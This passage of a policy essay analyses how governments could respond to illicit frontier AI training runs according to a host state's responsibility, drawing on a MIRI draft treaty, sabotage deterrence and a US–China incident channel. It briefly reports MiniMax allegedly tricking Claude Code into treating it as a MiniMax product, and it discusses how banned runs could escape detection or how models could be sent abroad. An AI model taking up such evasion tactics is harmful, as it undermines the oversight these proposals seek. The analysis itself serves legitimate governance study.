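The agencies wrote that the copying was "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness supports level 3 if the government could have stopped the companies, which it surely could. The agencies offered no evidence for the claim there, and they did not accuse the government of ordering the copying. Some of the conduct they describe looks more like a company saving money than an official operation. For example, MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

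The advisory also contains a mistake that should make readers careful with its details. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may well have copied both for later work, and the error doesn't undermine the general accusation. But officials who got the dates wrong may also have used a phrase like "government awareness" loosely.

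Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. This doesn't show whether China directed the copying, because a government might respond this way if it had, or if it thought the accusation was a pretext for trade restrictions. The threat does show that China knew about the dispute by September 2026, so it can't claim to have been unaware of any copying after that. Inaction would not necessarily be a failing, though, because the companies broke a foreign company's terms of use, which governments don't normally have to enforce.

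Copying would also make illicit training harder to detect. The three agencies argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models. They say that distillation makes development faster and much cheaper. Under a ban, a developer with access to a strong model might therefore reach dangerous capabilities with a training run small enough to fit in a warehouse, or even one below the legal limit. The host government could then truthfully say it had seen nothing unusual in its customs or electricity records.

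## Choosing a response to illicit AI training

Investigators may need months to determine how deeply a government was involved in an operation, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP can finish in four weeks. A government that discovers such a run in another country may therefore have to act before it knows the host state's level of responsibility. It also has to decide how much that level should affect its response.

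### Four positions

One option is for other governments to respond according to how much the host state is to blame. They would help a state at level 1 or 2, put pressure on one at levels 3 to 6, and treat the run as the state's own act from level 7 upwards. This matches the response to the reason the run is continuing. Help can provide inspectors to a country that has none able to inspect a data centre, and pressure can give a minister who is protecting a developer a reason to stop. It also encourages honesty, because most presidents will prefer to report an illicit site if reporting it brings technicians and hiding it brings sanctions.

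Another view is that other governments should stop a dangerous run whatever the host state's level of responsibility. The model would do the same damage whether the state ordered the training or a private group did it in secret, and the victims could live anywhere. Governments can impose penalties later, but they can't recall a model once somebody has copied it. Shutting down the run also isn't a punishment, so governments needn't establish who is responsible first, just as firefighters may break down an innocent homeowner's door without knowing who started the fire.

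A fixed duty would be stricter than due diligence, which requires only reasonable steps. Each state would guarantee that nobody carries out a banned run on its territory, and if somebody did, the state would have breached its duty, whatever it knew. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is a precedent, since it makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. The accuser would only have to prove that the run happened and where, and officials would gain nothing by not looking for banned runs. The response to a breach could be milder than an attack on the country, such as making the state pay for the shutdown and accept inspectors for some years.

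One argument for demanding strong proof before any coercion is that a mistake could do serious harm. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over alleged stockpiles of banned weapons that inspectors never found. Similar mistakes are easy to make about data centres, because one training a banned model can look from outside much like one answering lawful customers' questions. A government with its own AI companies might also use a ban as an excuse to cripple a foreign competitor. If the host state has nuclear weapons, a mistaken strike could start a war that kills more people than the suspected model would have.

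These positions conflict less than they seem to. Stopping a training run requires good evidence of what the chips are doing, but not of who ordered it, whereas penalising a government requires evidence of what its officials knew and did. Someone can therefore demand strong proof that a run exists and still support stopping it before anyone has settled the host state's level of responsibility.

### How the MIRI draft treats host states

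The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several of these ideas. It bans training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the host state must submit the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the limit on further training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

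The limit on clusters matters as much as the limits on runs. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who wants to finish a banned run sooner needs a larger cluster, and hiding one is itself a breach, so other governments could object as soon as they found the chips, without proving what they were for.

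The draft is less clear about a host state's duties when it didn't know about the illicit training. Under Article IV, members agree "to not permit" banned runs by anyone in their jurisdiction, and a member that discovers one must halt and report it. But a government arguably can't permit a run it doesn't know about. Article I sounds more like a fixed duty, because members must prevent anyone within their borders from developing superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. For small groups of chips, Article V requires only "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody combines them. A host state at level 2 could therefore breach one article while complying with another.

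If one member suspects another, the procedure is quick by diplomatic standards:

1. The suspected state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree.
3. The suspected state opens the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
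4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions under Article XII include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them when there is "credible evidence" that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. They are a last resort, so except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to change a regime or take territory. Other members promise not to retaliate.

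Under the draft, the test for Protective Actions depends on the danger, whatever the host state's level of responsibility. The definition of danger is broad, because members must assume that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A professor who exceeded the limit by accident would fall into the same legal category as an army trying to build a weapon, although the requirement that the action be necessary and proportionate should rule out an air strike in the professor's case.

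The draft does not define "credible evidence", and anyone who wants strong proof will object to that. A member can also act without the council's approval, since the council reviews the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit, and that explicit rules at least make abuse harder. Their reply is reasonable, but a review after a bombing does little to protect a country that turns out to have been innocent.

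The council's more serious flaw is that either member can block an inspection of itself, because both must agree to it. If the suspected site were in China or the United States, the formal procedure would stop at the request for an explanation, and the other country could only accept the answer or act alone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version written for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15 that approves inspections by majority vote. A great power could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it would have to do so publicly after losing a vote.

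### Countries outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. Companies in non-member countries could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. It would still face Protective Actions if it resumed dangerous work after leaving.

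A treaty can't bind a country that never joined it, so a non-member that hosts a large training run hasn't broken the agreement. Whether it was unable or unwilling to stop the run matters little legally. Its level of responsibility still matters for diplomacy, because a non-member that would close the site if asked is much easier to deal with than one that is funding it. The promise not to retaliate doesn't bind non-members either, and existing legal limits on force would still apply to any strike against them.

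In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) plans for a world in which NATO's members and China sign but some countries less able to develop advanced AI stay out. Finke also assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under these conditions, Finke would let a member withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is four months because the fastest completion of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider obtained enough chips and started building.

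Four months is probably too short for the safeguards that Scher and colleagues want, such as removing a departing member's chips. But Finke's reasoning shows why one host state could matter so much. If members let an outsider complete a large training run, some would have a respectable reason to leave and start their own. The response therefore has to reassure the other members as well as deal with the host state.

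### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other without an agreement. Barnett and Scher describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries slow their rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) whose name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This approach is attractive because rivals don't have to trust each other or negotiate much.

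Barnett and Scher think this could be stable only if countries can both see and sabotage each other's projects. A developer's security would have to stop a criminal gang from stealing the model but still let in a rival government's saboteurs. They rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and low in the coordinated halt they prefer.

Deterrence also depends on the host state's level of responsibility. Leaders who ordered a training run can call it off to avoid sabotage. At levels 3 to 6, the threat might persuade a government to restrain a developer it has been protecting. But a government that doesn't know about the site can't respond to a threat, and a secret private developer has presumably already accepted the risk of losing the chips. Sabotage might still stop that developer's run, even though the threat didn't deter it. Deterrence is therefore best suited to large state projects,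 where a mistake is also most likely to start a war.

### The argument from existing law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. It relies on the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which governments should not postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law and combines it with the human right to life, which it says requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. It concludes that states must act to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

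If they are right, a host state could not excuse itself by saying it had no law on large training runs, because it should have passed one. The duty would also cover countries that stayed out of a treaty. This would be a substantial gain for anyone who favours a fixed duty.

The argument is much less helpful in a dispute over a particular training run. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is contested. A duty to regulate also doesn't imply a specific limit, such as 10^24 FLOP, so a government could pass a mild law on AI safety and say that it had complied. Druzin and colleagues also find that existing AI laws, including the European Union's, don't directly address the risk of extinction. If so, nearly every government is failing in the same duty, probably including the accuser. Existing law might help persuade countries to join an agreement,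 but it can hardly replace one.

### Speed, warnings and feigned weakness

Much of the disagreement about blame depends on how quickly a run becomes dangerous. At a cautious speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 1,000 H100s take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 take about three days, and 100,000 take about seven hours. The MIRI draft assumes a higher speed, which would cut the 29 days to about 12. Its procedure needs about six days, plus whatever time the council spends deliberating. That could stop the 29-day run if somebody noticed it in the first three weeks, but the three-day run would finish before the host state had to explain itself. The fastest runs need the sites that are hardest to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

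However, a training run can exceed the legal limit without producing a dangerous model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. A run slightly over the limit might produce a model no more capable than one anybody can download. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, and because better methods get more out of the same computation. These are good reasons to forbid such a run, but they are not enough on their own to justify bombing the site where it takes place.

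Asking for help may also warn the operators. The draft lets officials search vehicles during the 24 hours before an inspection, which should stop anyone from driving away with the chips but wouldn't stop them from sending the model abroad over the internet. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and a developer with enough chips elsewhere could resume training from a half-finished model. The requesting government should therefore ask the host state to cut the site's power and internet connection before telling anyone there why. If the requesting government suspects that a ministry is helping the operators, it should approach the national leaders instead.

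The same deadline makes it more attractive for a government to pretend it can't stop the training. A government that shelters hackers has to look incompetent for years, but one that shelters a 29-day training run has to do so for only a month. The run would finish before the first course did if other governments responded by sending instructors and waiting.

Demanding the same result from every state would remove this advantage, but if any banned run counts as a failure, a government that discovers one has a reason to shut it down secretly. The rest of the world would then never learn whether the model had got out. A better test is to ask for something that even a weak government can give, such as permission. A country without any computer experts can still tell its electricity company to disconnect a building, or let foreign technicians do the work. A government that refuses both can be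 treated as unwilling, at least for the next few weeks. The requesting government should ask for the power cut first, because an honest government may object to foreigners on its soil, as Indonesia did over piracy.

The demand for strong proof looks different once the cost of acting is part of the calculation. Suppose *p* is the probability that a suspected site is really carrying out the run, *H* is the expected harm if it finishes, *s* is the chance that a response stops it, and *W* is the expected cost of the response, including any war. The response is worthwhile if:

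*p × s × H > W*

If the expected harm is 20 times the cost of the response, and the response works half the time, it is worthwhile once the probability that the site hosts the illicit run exceeds 10 per cent. A consensual power cut does very little harm, so a modest suspicion is enough. A strike on a nuclear-armed state might do as much harm as the run itself, and with a 50 per cent chance of success, it would not be justified even if the site were certain to host the run. The standard of proof should therefore rise with the severity of the response. But people who think a run could cause human extinction will enter an enormous value for *H*, and the formula will then justify force on very weak evidence. This is a reason to set the standard of proof before a government has to choose one while frightened.

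### Level against time

The table shows how the response could depend on both the host state's level and the time left before the model becomes dangerous. "Disrupt" means using the mildest method that would work. The MIRI draft describes chips that the council could switch off remotely. This would be far safer than sabotage or a strike, but smuggled chips might lack the feature. Many entries in the last column would be unlawful today without the host state's consent.

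| Level | Months left | Weeks left | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Send evidence, inspectors and equipment, and let local police close the site | Ask for an immediate power cut and offer technicians | Ask for a power cut within hours. Disrupt the run only if the government can't act in time |
| 3 | Set a deadline for closing the site, with penalties for delay | Ask for a power cut and an inspection within a day. Disrupt the run if the government refuses | Disrupt the run if the government refuses or doesn't answer within hours |
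| 4 to 6 | As above, but impose penalties sooner and keep details from officials who are helping | Approach only the national leaders. Disrupt the run if they refuse | Disrupt the run and tell the leaders as it happens |
| 7, 9 and 10 | Treat the run as the state's own breach: demand an end to it, stop chip sales and impose sanctions | Give the leaders a short deadline, then disrupt the run | Disrupt the run if the evidence is strong and the risk of war is acceptable |
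| 8 | Tell the national leaders and help them regain control | Ask the leaders to cut the power | Ask for a power cut within hours. Disrupt the run if they can't enforce it |

The responses differ most when there are months left and least when there are days left. Three invented countries that have all joined an agreement like MIRI's illustrate this.

In Corvia, foreign investigators trace 1,000 missing H100s to a warehouse, where a training run to 10^24 FLOP has about 20 days left. The government has nobody who could tell what the chips are doing. The president agrees to help, the electricity company disconnects the building that afternoon, and foreign technicians arrive two days later to examine the machines with the local police. This is level 2 conduct at worst. Judging by blame and judging by danger lead to the same response, and because the president consented, nobody needs strong proof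 beforehand. If the warehouse turned out to belong to a film studio, the studio would lose a few days of work and be owed some compensation. Under a strict fixed duty, the run would still count as Corvia's failure. Requiring regular inspections afterwards would be sensible, but a heavy penalty would give the next president a reason to keep quiet.

Dorland has the same kind of warehouse, also with 20 days left, but a much more capable government. Its electricity company disconnects illegal cryptocurrency miners within days. But the justice minister says that only a court can act against the warehouse and that the first hearing is in six weeks. Dorland now knows about the run, so it is probably at level 3 or above, though an independent court can be slow for honest reasons. Sanctions alone would be too slow, judging by the record of penalties on states that protect hackers.

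Other governments should instead ask Dorland for a temporary power cut, which its electricity company can evidently carry out without a court, or for an inspection that leaves the machines in place. If Dorland refuses both and the council moves quickly, the draft's timetable leaves nearly two weeks to disrupt the run. At that point, whether the minister is taking bribes, protecting a favoured company or secretly helping it mainly affects how much warning to give before the deadline, since an official who is helping the operators would pass the warning on. It will also decide who faces penalties afterwards.

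In Estmar, the defence ministry owns a front company that is using 10,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 290 days. Foreign intelligence agencies discover the run a month in. It passed the legal limit on its third day, but if the model becomes dangerous only towards the end, there may be as much as eight months left to respond. Nobody can be sure of that, so a careful government would plan for less time.

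Here the right response depends on the level. Investigators who looked no further than the front company might put Estmar at level 2 and send their evidence to the defence ministry. With months to spare, they can find out who pays the company and who receives its reports. If the national leaders don't know about the project, Estmar is at level 8, and one private call to them could end the run. If they approved it, Estmar is at level 9, and other governments have to change the leaders' minds. Sanctions might do that. If the leaders approved the project because they feared falling behind, an assurance that rivals aren't secretly doing the same might also work. If Estmar had nuclear weapons, such bargaining might be the only acceptable option, however strong the evidence was.

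### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that would run MIRI's council, agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which followed President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

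The agreement contains no limit on training. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the statements that followed provided for talks but set no enforceable rule. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of the technology.

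It is also unclear what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the threshold for using the channel and the kind of notice each side would give were both unclear. Bessent later said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But as of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, but the agreement Bessent described afterwards was about military decisions, not training runs, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

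An American official could presumably use such a channel to ask China to stop a run. But accusing a rival of hosting an illegal model is very different from warning it about one's own. If there were no ban, the Chinese official could reply that the run was lawful, and silence would prove little unless China had a duty to answer. Both governments should also keep a dated record of every request, to avoid a repeat of the 2021 dispute between Washington and Moscow over ransomware. The MIRI draft's deadlines of 36 hours and five days would help, as would a named official on each side who could reach the national leader directly.

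The channel might be more useful when the run is in a third country. Washington and Beijing could compare what they know about a site in Corvia or Dorland and make the request together. The host state would find a joint request harder to dismiss as a trick by one of them. They could also warn each other before disrupting a run, so that neither mistakes the operation for the start of a wider attack.

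Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the steps governments could take now. In a later stage of their plan, the United States and China would notify each other before training or deploying models above an agreed size, and would exchange confidential lists of their data centres every year. Either country would then have a specific and fairly neutral reason to call about an unannounced training run or an unlisted data centre.
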